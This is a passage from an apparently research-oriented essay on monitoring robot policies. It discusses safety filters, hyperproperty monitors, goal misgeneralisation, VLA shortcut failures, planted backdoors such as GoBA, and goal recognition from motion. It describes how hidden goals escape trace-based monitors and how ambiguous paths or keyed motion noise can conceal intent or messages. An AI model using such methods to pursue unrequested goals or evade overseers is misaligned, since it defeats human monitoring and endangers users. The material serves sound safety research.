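This independence lets one filter guard policies for many tasks, but it also leaves a policy free to pursue a hidden goal by safe means. The second point is an inference from the theorem of Oh and colleagues, who do not draw it themselves. Every step of their proof still holds if *r* is replaced by a bounded reward for an outcome that nobody requested. A policy trained to the optimum on that hidden reward, with the filter in place, achieves as much of it as any safe policy could.

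In a hypothetical example, a robot is holding a tin, and a person is standing directly in front of it. Two bins are behind the person, one to the left and one equally far to the right, and the user has asked for the tin to go in the left one. One policy was trained with a reward of 1 for a tin in the left bin, and another with the same reward for a tin in the right bin, both with *γ* = 0.99. The direct path to either bin takes 50 steps but brings the arm too close to the person, so the filter blocks it. The shortest safe path to either bin takes 60 steps.

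Staying safe lowers each policy's return under its own reward from 0.99<sup>50</sup>, about 0.61, to 0.99<sup>60</sup>, about 0.55, but the right-bin policy earns nothing under the instructed reward. The two movements are mirror images, with the same distances and speeds at every step, so the filter computes the same margin for both.

This inference concerns what a policy with a hidden goal can achieve. It doesn't show how often training produces such a policy. If the hidden goal requires a dangerous state, a perfect filter blocks that state, and the policy can achieve at most the best safe substitute. The result covers policies optimised with the filter in place. A policy trained without it may keep proposing unsafe shortcuts, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which repeated overrides made such policies oscillate. Frequent overrides would be worth investigating, but an honest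 policy trained without the filter could also cause them.

Looking in the bins is enough to tell these two policies apart, and designers could add "tin in the right-hand bin" to the failure set. Neither measure would detect a policy that uses the correct bin today but would use the wrong one in other circumstances.

### One trace and many

Runtime verification checks running systems against formal rules. Its simplest rules are trace properties, which each trace satisfies or breaks on its own. A trace property is a safety property if every violation occurs by some finite point in the trace and nothing later can undo it.

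"The gripper never comes within 0.1 m of a person" is a safety property, because the record up to the first breach proves the violation. "The tin eventually reaches the bin" is not a safety property, because a tin that hasn't arrived yet could still arrive later. With a two-minute deadline, the second requirement becomes a safety property, even though a late tin endangers nobody. The filters described earlier all enforce safety properties.

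Other rules relate several traces to one another. Clarkson and Schneider named these rules "hyperproperties" in 2008. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible traces together. A standard example from computer security is noninterference, which keeps secrets hidden from an observer. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains that noninterference requires runs that differ only in their secret inputs to look the same from outside.

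A similar rule for the kitchen would be that the user's presence must not affect where the tin goes:

For any two traces *π* and *π*′, if the instruction and the objects are the same in both, the tin ends up in the same bin.

No single trace can break this rule, but a pair can.

Suppose policy A always uses the left bin, as instructed, while policy B uses the left bin when the user is in the room and the right bin otherwise. When the user is in the room, both policies produce the same trace. A monitor whose verdict depends only on that trace will flag both policies or neither. A larger network or better training data would not change this, because the input would still be the same.

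Policies that start each chunk from random noise produce different traces even in the same situation. If each trace is as likely under A as under B while the user is present, *M* flags A and B equally often, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

If the probabilities differ slightly, a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of traces. With a distance of 0.03 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor that reads a single trace can catch B at most 8% of the time. Small differences add up over many rollouts, but if the probabilities are identical while the user is present, a thousand such rollouts are no more informative than one.

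This argument applies only to monitors whose sole input is the trace. Even when A and B move identically, their internal activity and training records might differ. A rollout with the user absent would also distinguish them, but, as with the mug, it wouldn't show whether B had a hidden goal or was making a mistake, since several rewards can fit the same behaviour.

### Enforcing rules about many traces

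A filter can enforce a minimum gap by changing one command. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) asked whether a similar mechanism could enforce a hyperproperty by correcting a system's output as it runs. They require the enforcer to be sound, meaning that the corrected system always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the enforcer leaves the output alone for as long as the system can still comply.

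Enforcement is possible in principle when a known number of runs happen in parallel. Coenen and colleagues turn the rule into a game between the enforcer and its environment, solve the game in advance, and have the enforcer follow the winning strategy. They tested this on a program that shares a resource between two processes, with the rule that swapping the processes' roles must also swap their access. For pairs of runs, building and solving the game took 313 seconds, after which the enforcer handled 10,000 steps in about 0.15 seconds. With more than two runs, construction had not finished after two hours.

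A household robot performs its rollouts one after another, with no fixed limit on their number. For systems like this, Coenen and colleagues studied rules that begin "for all traces" in HyperLTL, a standard logic for hyperproperties. They proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such rule, whether a sound and transparent enforcer exists.

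Their proof starts from the problem of whether any system can satisfy a given rule of this kind, which was already known to be undecidable. They add a clause to the rule requiring outputs to be identical for as long as the inputs are identical. This clause prevents the enforcer from changing its responses based on earlier runs, so an enforcer exists exactly when some system satisfies the original rule. An algorithm that decides whether an enforcer exists would therefore also solve the undecidable problem.

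Some rules may still be enforceable. Coenen and colleagues also give an algorithm with a weaker guarantee: it completes the current run correctly but does not ensure that the next run can be completed correctly. However, even successful enforcement can preserve the wrong behaviour. If policy B's first rollout happens while the user is out, the tin goes into the right-hand bin. The enforcer cannot change a finished run, so to keep the kitchen rule it would have to send every later tin to the right-hand bin too.

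Raising an alarm when a rule is broken is easier than confirming that the rule holds. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) shows that finite observations can refute many "for all traces" rules but never confirm one, unless it is trivially true. Two matching rollouts that end at different bins are enough to refute the kitchen rule, but it would remain unproven even if thousands ended at the same bin.

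Monitors generally cannot check rules of the form "for every trace there is another trace such that…", because a missing trace could always appear later. Chalupa and colleagues let the monitor construct some of the traces it needs instead of waiting for them. A robot simulator might generate the rollout in which the user is absent, but the verdict would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties with Circuits*, note that existing methods often assume the monitor can restart the system or observe all its runs. Researchers in a laboratory can reset a kitchen and run the robot again without the user, but a monitor on a working robot usually can't. The design in the paper avoids these assumptions and adds only constant time per event. In exchange, each part of its rule examines one trace at a time, so the rule can't express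 the comparison between bins.

### The case for monitoring hazards alone

An engineer could accept both arguments and still spend the whole budget on hazard monitoring. The safety part of Oh and colleagues' theorem covers any sequence of policies from any learning algorithm. A perfect filter restrains clumsy, backdoored and malicious policies equally well, without needing to distinguish between them. Judgements about intent can be wrong, and an attacker who knows how intent is tested can train a policy to pass the test.

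Physical harm is also the main reason to worry more about a robot than a chatbot. If a policy with a hidden preference for the right-hand bin never hurts anyone or damages anything, it is only a nuisance to its user, and an accurate monitor of intent might not be worth building.

This is a good argument for building the filter first, but it assumes that the filter is perfect. Oh and colleagues report that exact methods do not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their simulated car had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. Learned filters make mistakes, and tests with ordinary policies may not find them all. A policy optimised for a dangerous outcome could learn to reach the states that the filter misjudges.

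Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person in their operating area. Its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company relies on several layers of protection and treats none of them as perfect.

### Naming more hazards

The best way to extend hazard monitoring is to add more hazards to the list, including ones that depend on what objects are and how people use them. A robot can avoid hitting anyone and still set a glass of water on a power strip or hand someone a knife blade first. Researchers call avoiding such hazards semantic safety. If the right-hand bin were a pan of hot oil, a semantic monitor could stop the robot from putting the tin there, even with no information about the policy's goal.

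*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV Benchmark, which tests how well AI models judge these hazards. The team used text and image generators to create undesirable situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. The benchmark contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The team also generated "robot constitutions", written rules for a model to apply when it judges an action. With these constitutions, the highest alignment rate (agreement with human judgements) was 84.3%, so roughly one judgement in six was still wrong by the benchmark's standard.

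*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models notice danger developing in video and respect a particular robot's physical limits. According to a summary of the results in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, models understood risks better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's physical limits. Google has since added a benchmark for models that supervise a VLA. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes it as testing whether these models can enforce safety constraints, watch the surroundings, check whether an action is feasible and ask a person for clarification.

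*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures semantic judgement more recently. It tested 16 existing models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks with a sequence of frames. The model had to identify any hazard, choose a response, such as proceeding, adding precautions or calling a human, and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, getting everything right on 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences.

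For a hazard monitor, the kind of error matters more than the total number of errors. When a task called for a refusal, a question, a precaution or human help, Opus 5.5 wrongly chose to go ahead in 4.6% of cases with single images and 3.4% with sequences. When going ahead was safe, it held back in 49.2% of cases with single images and 42.1% with sequences. A monitor with these error rates would approve few hazards but interrupt almost half of the harmless tasks.

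Recognising a hazard was also easier than dealing with it. On sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had identified the risk and chosen the right response.

Any harmful aim in an EmbodiSafety task is in the user's request. The benchmark does not test whether a model would notice another policy pursuing a goal the user never requested. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) also found no end-to-end benchmark that scores how well real robots fulfil real users' intentions over repeated sessions.

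### Harms that are not on the list

Critics can object that hazard monitoring alone is not enough because a list of hazards will miss harms that nobody named, harms that come later, and harms that result from a series of individually permitted steps. There is a partial answer to each objection.

Hospital records can add many hazards to the list that an engineer would not think of, and the monitor can then check every policy for them. But users don't know about a hidden goal, so they may have no reason to list its outcome. Suppose a robot keeps putting one person's hearing aid in a drawer. This looks like tidying, and a rule against putting things in drawers would make the robot much less useful.

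A filter can catch delayed harm because reachability analysis covers all future times. But a least-restrictive filter intervenes only at the last moment when it can still prevent the harm. If a robot takes milk out of the fridge and leaves it on the counter, the milk will spoil in a few hours. By the time the filter would intervene, the rollout may be over and the robot switched off. Designers could fix this by forbidding milk on the counter at the end of a rollout, but only if they anticipated the problem.

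Steps that are each permitted can cause harm in the wrong order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks and checks whether agents take the risk-reducing steps in the right order. A hazard monitor can enforce a known order by keeping a record of what the robot has already done, because the whole sequence appears in one trace.

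A monitor that stores only one trace cannot detect harm that is spread over many rollouts. Suppose a care-home robot has ten minutes to bring each resident a glass of water. One resident always waits nine minutes, while the others wait three. Every delivery meets the limit, so the pattern is visible only to someone who compares deliveries. Clarkson and Schneider's examples of hyperproperties include service-level agreements, which may limit the average response time. The longer wait may still have an innocent cause, such as the resident living at the far end of the corridor.

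A hidden goal that is only a nuisance in one place may be dangerous in another. Oh and colleagues' filter remains valid only while the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. If the policy that prefers the right-hand bin moves from a kitchen to a hospital ward, it might put a used syringe, instead of a tin, into a bin of clean linen. The designers would need a new failure set for the ward, and they would write a better one if they knew about the preference.

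## Wrong goals pursued through ordinary motion

The two policies with different bins were hypothetical, but researchers have recorded many real policies that move competently toward something nobody requested. Most of these wrong goals arose by accident from gaps in the training data. Researchers planted the others to study backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present.

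### The agent that ran past the coin

An early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

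Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If the agent got stuck at the first obstacle, that would be a capability failure instead.

Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little of the intended reward in the new situation, and on average its trajectories *τ* must satisfy

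*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would produce the trajectory, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the same average for "devices", policies that aren't optimised for anything. An agent rewarded for going right is much more likely than an arbitrary policy to dodge every obstacle and end at the wall. The result depends on how much weight each reward and each device gets beforehand. Langosco and colleagues computed the two averages for a small grid world. For the video games, they proposed a plausible goal and checked that the behaviour fitted it.

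More than one goal can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall wall, though further experiments favoured "move right". In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no way to learn which goal the designers meant.

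Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to miss it.

### How a robot can do without the instruction

Robot training data often contain a similar coincidence. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LangForce* that a human operator usually performs one task repeatedly in a fixed scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can infer the task from the image without using the instruction.

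They express this with conditional mutual information. Let *v* be the camera images, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. The quantity *I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the images are known:

*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) = *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) − *H*(*ℓ* | *a*, *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

Here *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) is the entropy of the instruction given the images, meaning the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing them. The inequality holds because the term after the minus sign can't be negative. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) is zero, so the mutual information is zero too. The instruction then doesn't help predict the action, and a policy that ignores it can fit the demonstrations as well as one that follows it. If ten tasks are equally common in one scene, *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) is log<sub>2</sub>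 10, about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction will often do the wrong task.

The argument shows that such data give a policy no reason to use the words. The policy may still use them, because a VLA starts from a vision-language model that can already connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs. *APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) offers a reason why this knowledge may not help. Each frame of a demonstration has its own image and action, but all the frames share one instruction, so the images vary far more than the instructions. The network that produces the movement starts from random parameters and quickly learns to rely on visual cues. Training it jointly with the vision-language model can then damage that model's original language abilities.

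Lian and colleagues tested how well a robot policy performs when its instructions are hidden throughout training. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, this vision-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with language. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In three of LIBERO's four suites, each scene has only one task, and the vision-only policy scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one kitchen, and the vision-only policy scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the policy trained with language. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score at most 10%.

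A policy can therefore pass much of a standard benchmark without using the instructions. But Lian and colleagues' policy was never given any, and a policy trained with instructions might still depend on them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from policies that had trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. Some of the loss may have occurred because an empty instruction was unfamiliar input, so these figures don't measure exactly how much each policy relied on the words.

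### Asking for a different object

A better test keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction. Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark for this purpose. Its 50 tasks give new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes, including some with objects that the policy never saw during its final training. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether it touched the object from the scene's original training task.

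OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of attempts and the original one in 83.6%. It completed the requested task 0.4% of the time and the original task, which was not requested, 78.6% of the time. π0.5 did better, but it still completed the original task far more often (60.9%) than the requested one (13.2%).

The original object seems to draw the arm toward it. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions, average success for three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do some of the requested tasks they had failed when the original object was in view.

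Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of the words. At each query, their method computes one movement from the images alone, *a*<sub>v</sub>, and another from the images and the instruction, *a*<sub>vℓ</sub>. It then exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*<sub>v</sub> + *ω*(*a*<sub>vℓ</sub> − *a*<sub>v</sub>)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left based on the images alone, but 8 cm left when the model also receives the instruction. The instruction has shifted the movement 2 cm to the right. Setting *ω* = 3 triples that shift to 6 cm, so the arm moves only 4 cm left. With a separately trained vision-only model used for *a*<sub>v</sub>, this method raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. Evidently, the instructions were already shifting π0.5's movements toward the requested task, but too little to outweigh the effect of the images.

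Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a similar test on real robots as well as in simulation. They changed only the object named in the instruction and recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to reach or handle. Two of the four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict future camera images.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
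|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots skilfully carried out the wrong task. On the real robots, π0.5 picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. Both objects were visible and within reach, so nothing in the scene prevented the robot from following the instruction. Jiang and colleagues could also decode the requested object from the policies' internal activity, so the policies had encoded the instruction in some form.

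The simulated tests exaggerate how often a household robot would do this, because LIBERO's training data link scenes and tasks unusually tightly. Changing how the policy learns reduces the problem. Xu and colleagues looked at results on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, when the instruction named a different object. They found that π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in any suite. The researchers then trained a policy in two stages, teaching the action network to move from images alone before introducing words, and it succeeded 12% to 62% of the time across the four suites.

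### Instructions that call up familiar movements

The instruction still affected how these policies moved, even though it rarely determined the target. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence on LIBERO's object tasks, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, suggest that an instruction often works like a label that retrieves a movement from training. In one example, π0.5 was told to put a plate on a cabinet. It cleanly grasped a bowl and put that there instead, because it had practised that task. They ran 381 tests in which they changed the instruction or moved objects, and compared what the robot did with its training tasks. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of cases, usually the scene's original task and sometimes a different one from training.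 It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and its movement broke down in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the tests and mostly agreed about which behaviours were familiar. The researchers chose changes likely to expose the problem, so 69% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

The policy was also using its cameras to aim, not just replaying a recording. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the arm adjusted and followed it. In nine tests, they swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm tracked the object now in the original target's place, although the instruction named the other one.

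This matters for whether such a policy has a goal in Langosco and colleagues' sense. A policy that replayed a fixed sequence of motor commands would look more like a device than an agent. An arm that corrects its path to reach a displaced object is easier to explain as pursuing an outcome, such as "pick up whatever is in this spot". Nine tests are too few to settle the question, and a policy that has learned many similar movements could make small corrections without any general goal.

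Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the influence of the scene from that of the instruction. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of six VLAs still closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training, although the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes.

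The scene and the instruction both pointed to the old location, so this test couldn't show which had sent the arm there. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not move the objects and requested a different one. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies followed a scene shortcut, going to the location from the scene's original task. π0 and its relatives, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. They followed an instruction shortcut, in which a policy associates the words with a location instead of an object.

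This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly reached for the scene's original object. Both findings could be right if the original object happened to be where the requested object usually is, because the two shortcuts would then lead to the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues also used only five pairs of scenes and requests. Neither shortcut is visible when every object is in its usual place, because the arm then reaches the correct object.

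Chen and colleagues found a remedy similar to placing the coins randomly. They trained policies on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction required different movements, so the instruction alone no longer determined the movement. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. In simulation, using more of the original demonstrations did not close the gap. The change between scenes also had to be visible to the robot. When they mirrored some scenes front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image, and success on the familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

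### Moving when nobody has asked

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. All six started moving in every one of 200 episodes, and five of them completed tasks that nobody had requested, at rates of 30.5% to 94% of episodes.

The training data also explain this. Every demonstration shows a person doing a task, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the data contain no examples of waiting. In tests of two versions of GR00T N1.7, the instruction affected which task the robot did but didn't control whether it acted. Both versions followed the instruction when it named another feasible task in the kitchen, but when it described something impossible, they still completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 61% to 73% of episodes.

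Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six policies from moving. Jang and colleagues then trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. It no longer completed tasks in those cases, but its arm sometimes drifted, and it still started moving when the request was impossible.

### Goals that somebody planted

*TMT* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoors, compares three planted behaviours on LIBERO's ten longest tasks. The table shows success on the original task.

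| Backdoor | What the robot does under the trigger | Success without the trigger | Success under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Moves away from the task objects | 94.0% | 0% |
| GoBA | Picks up and carries off a different object | 95.0% | 0.4% |
| DropVLA | Opens its gripper early and spoils the grasp | 94.0% | 0% |

In one demonstration, the user asked the robot to put a can of alphabet soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. The robot appeared to malfunction under both BadVLA and DropVLA. Under BadVLA, it stopped doing the task. Under DropVLA, it approached one of the right objects, but the gripper opened and interrupted the task.

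GoBA is closer to the mug example. The robot ignored the soup and the sauce and instead approached, grasped and carried an object the instruction hadn't mentioned. Each step could belong to an ordinary task. In a test on a real arm, the user asked for a carrot to be put in a pot, but the robot grasped a knife and moved it toward the middle of the workspace. A hazard monitor that recognised knives might have intervened, but one that checked only distances and speeds would not have detected a problem.

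In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE. Across LIBERO's four suites, policies with these backdoors succeeded in 92.6% to 98.6% of episodes without the trigger and in none with it. INFUSE remained active after further training on clean data, so someone who downloads a policy and trains it for their own kitchen could unknowingly keep the backdoor.

These experiments show what a policy can do after someone has deliberately tampered with it, but they don't measure how many policies in use contain a backdoor.

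### What the outcome gives away

In nearly all of these cases, the wrong goal replaced the requested one. The agent missed the coin, or the robot picked up the wrong object. Anyone who looked in the basket would have seen that something was wrong.

Checking the outcome may come too late if, for example, the robot has already moved a knife. It also doesn't explain the failure. A log of completed tasks would show almost the same result for BadVLA and GoBA, although the robot in BadVLA abandoned its task and the one in GoBA competently carried off a different object. Outcome checks also catch a backdoor only in rollouts where the trigger appears.

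Planted goals are harder to find than shortcuts. A policy that has learned a shortcut will openly take the wrong object when someone asks for a different one, and standard tests miss this only because they rarely include such requests. A planted goal, or backdoor, is hidden by the person who planted it, who ties the behaviour to a cue that ordinary tests are unlikely to include, so the policy doesn't need to be aware that it is being tested.

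*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes deceptive reinforcement learning, where developers deliberately train a system to deceive, from deceptive alignment, where nobody rewards deception but a system with a misgeneralised goal and some awareness of its situation behaves well so that people will keep using it. There appears to be no published example of a robot policy that conceals a goal in this way without being trained to, or of one that completes its assigned task while secretly pursuing a second goal of its own.

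The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such policies don't exist, because few of these experiments could have found one. A CoinRun level ends when the agent touches the coin, so it can't show what the agent would have done next. Similarly, a test that stopped once both tins were in the basket would never record the robot carrying off the mug. Backdoor research can also overlook such policies. *PolicyGuard* (2026), another defence paper, defines a backdoored agent as one that follows a winning policy normally and a failing policy under the trigger. This definition excludes an agent that keeps winning under the trigger while also doing something else.

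In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent comes closer to pursuing a second goal alongside the task. It collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test reversed that ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them took time. If it still opened every chest, someone checking only the chests would consider the task done, but anyone watching the agent could see the detour.

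Designers can also make a robot serve a second purpose without an obvious detour. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, hide a signature in a robot's movements so that an owner can recognise a stolen policy on video. Many policies add a little random noise to each command. The method replaces this with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a chosen frequency band. Amir and colleagues prove that each command, taken alone, has the same probability distribution as before. The relation between successive commands does change, and someone with the key can detect this.

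Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) extended this to whole messages in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*. They assigned a different noise pattern to each symbol, and a receiver with the key checked which pattern best matched the recorded motion. Four real robots together transmitted an 8-bit message in 10 seconds. In simulation, a robot travelled to one of eight locations while its movements encoded the number of its destination, so an observer who checked only where it ended up would have missed the message.

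The designers added these signals openly, and the policies had no hidden goal of their own. Still, the experiments show that a robot can do its job and serve a second purpose with the same movements. Chang and colleagues don't claim that the signal is undetectable. An observer without the key can't read the message but might discover that the motion contains one.

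## Inferring a goal from the path the robot takes

The researchers in those experiments usually knew which wrong goal to look for, because they had planted it or arranged the scene to expose it. A monitor watching an unfamiliar policy has to infer the goal from the robot's movements, which researchers call goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which an observer sees an agent's first actions and assigns a probability to each goal on a finite list that includes the true one.

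### Two tins and a moving hand

Bayes' rule turns the problem around. Instead of asking directly which goal the path reveals, the observer asks how likely each goal would have been to produce that path:

P(*G* | path) ∝ P(path | *G*) × P(*G*)

P(*G*) is the probability of the goal before the robot moves. The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal on the list and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

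The harder part is P(path | *G*). Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that an agent tends to move efficiently and that wasteful paths are exponentially less likely. Suppose the hand started at *S* and is now at *Q*. Its waste with respect to a goal *G* is

*w*<sub>G</sub> = *C*(*S*→*Q*) + *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) − *V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*)

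Here *C*(*S*→*Q*) is the cost of the path so far, *V*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) is the lowest possible cost of finishing from *Q*, and *V*<sub>G</sub>(*S*) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. The probability of each goal is then

P(*G* | path) ∝ exp(−*β* *w*<sub>G</sub>) × P(*G*)

The rationality weight *β* sets how strongly waste counts against a goal. Dragan and Srinivasa build it into the cost.

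Suppose two tins stand at (−5, 60) and (5, 60), measured in centimetres, and the hand starts at (0, 0). Cost is path length, *β* is 1 per cm, and both tins are equally likely to be the goal at first. The hand moves straight to (0, 30). Both tins are now 30.4 cm away, so the odds are still even.

The hand then moves straight to (2, 45). It has travelled 45.1 cm, with 15.3 cm left to the right-hand tin or 16.6 cm to the left-hand one. The direct trip to either tin is 60.2 cm, so the waste is 0.22 cm for the right-hand tin and 1.48 cm for the left-hand one. Since exp(−0.22) is 0.80 and exp(−1.48) is 0.23, the right-hand tin has a probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.23), or about 0.78. The left-hand tin still has a probability of about 0.22, even though the hand is three-quarters of the way up the table.

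The answer depends heavily on *β*. The same position gives 0.56 when *β* is 0.2 per cm and 0.998 when it is 5 per cm. An observer therefore needs to know roughly how efficiently this robot usually moves.

The length of the path so far is the same whichever tin is the target, so it cancels when the observer divides by the total. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, by Masters and Sardina, shows that for path planning the goal probabilities can be calculated from only the starting point and the current location. The probability would therefore still be 0.78 if the hand had wandered all over the table before reaching (2, 45).

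### Legible and ambiguous paths

Dragan and Srinivasa wanted robots to make their goals obvious to people nearby. They call a path legible if an observer can infer the goal quickly and confidently, and they score it by averaging the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement, makes early clues count for more. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses the score, with path length as the cost, as in the tin example.

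The table compares three ways of reaching the right-hand tin at constant speed.

| Path to the right-hand tin | Length | Probability of the right-hand tin halfway through | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60.2 cm | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Bending right, through (10, 30) | 62.0 cm | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Up the middle to (0, 45), then right | 60.8 cm | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The straight path is the most efficient, but the probability of the correct tin doesn't reach 0.9 until the hand has covered about 74% of the distance. The tins are close together, so much of the best path to one is nearly the best path to the other. This makes the robot's goal ambiguous even though it isn't trying to mislead anyone. The robot can remove most of the doubt by exaggerating its movement to the right, which adds 1.8 cm to the path.

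Hiding the target adds even less distance. The path up the middle keeps the odds exactly even for the first 45 cm and adds only 0.6 cm, or 1%, to the journey. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce paths at any requested level of legibility, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and tested it on simulated reaching tasks with two targets. They note that ambiguity could help a robot in adversarial settings. A policy with a hidden goal could also learn to produce ambiguous paths.

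The efficiency assumption also needs checking against real observers and robots. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for two tests. In one, people watched a video of a reach toward one of two objects placed close together and stopped it when they thought they knew the target. The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct answers, compared with 5.73 for the efficient paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the legible and efficient paths was statistically significant but small.

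The other test was whether a path matched what people had expected. People expected the direct path from a simulated dot and a human arm, but from a two-armed robot called HERB they expected it no more than the exaggerated one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

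### Learning how a robot moves toward each goal

Robot policies trained on demonstrations have habits that path length doesn't capture. They may take a wide path around a familiar cabinet or pause before a grasp. Newer methods learn what movement toward each goal looks like instead of assuming the robot will take a short path.

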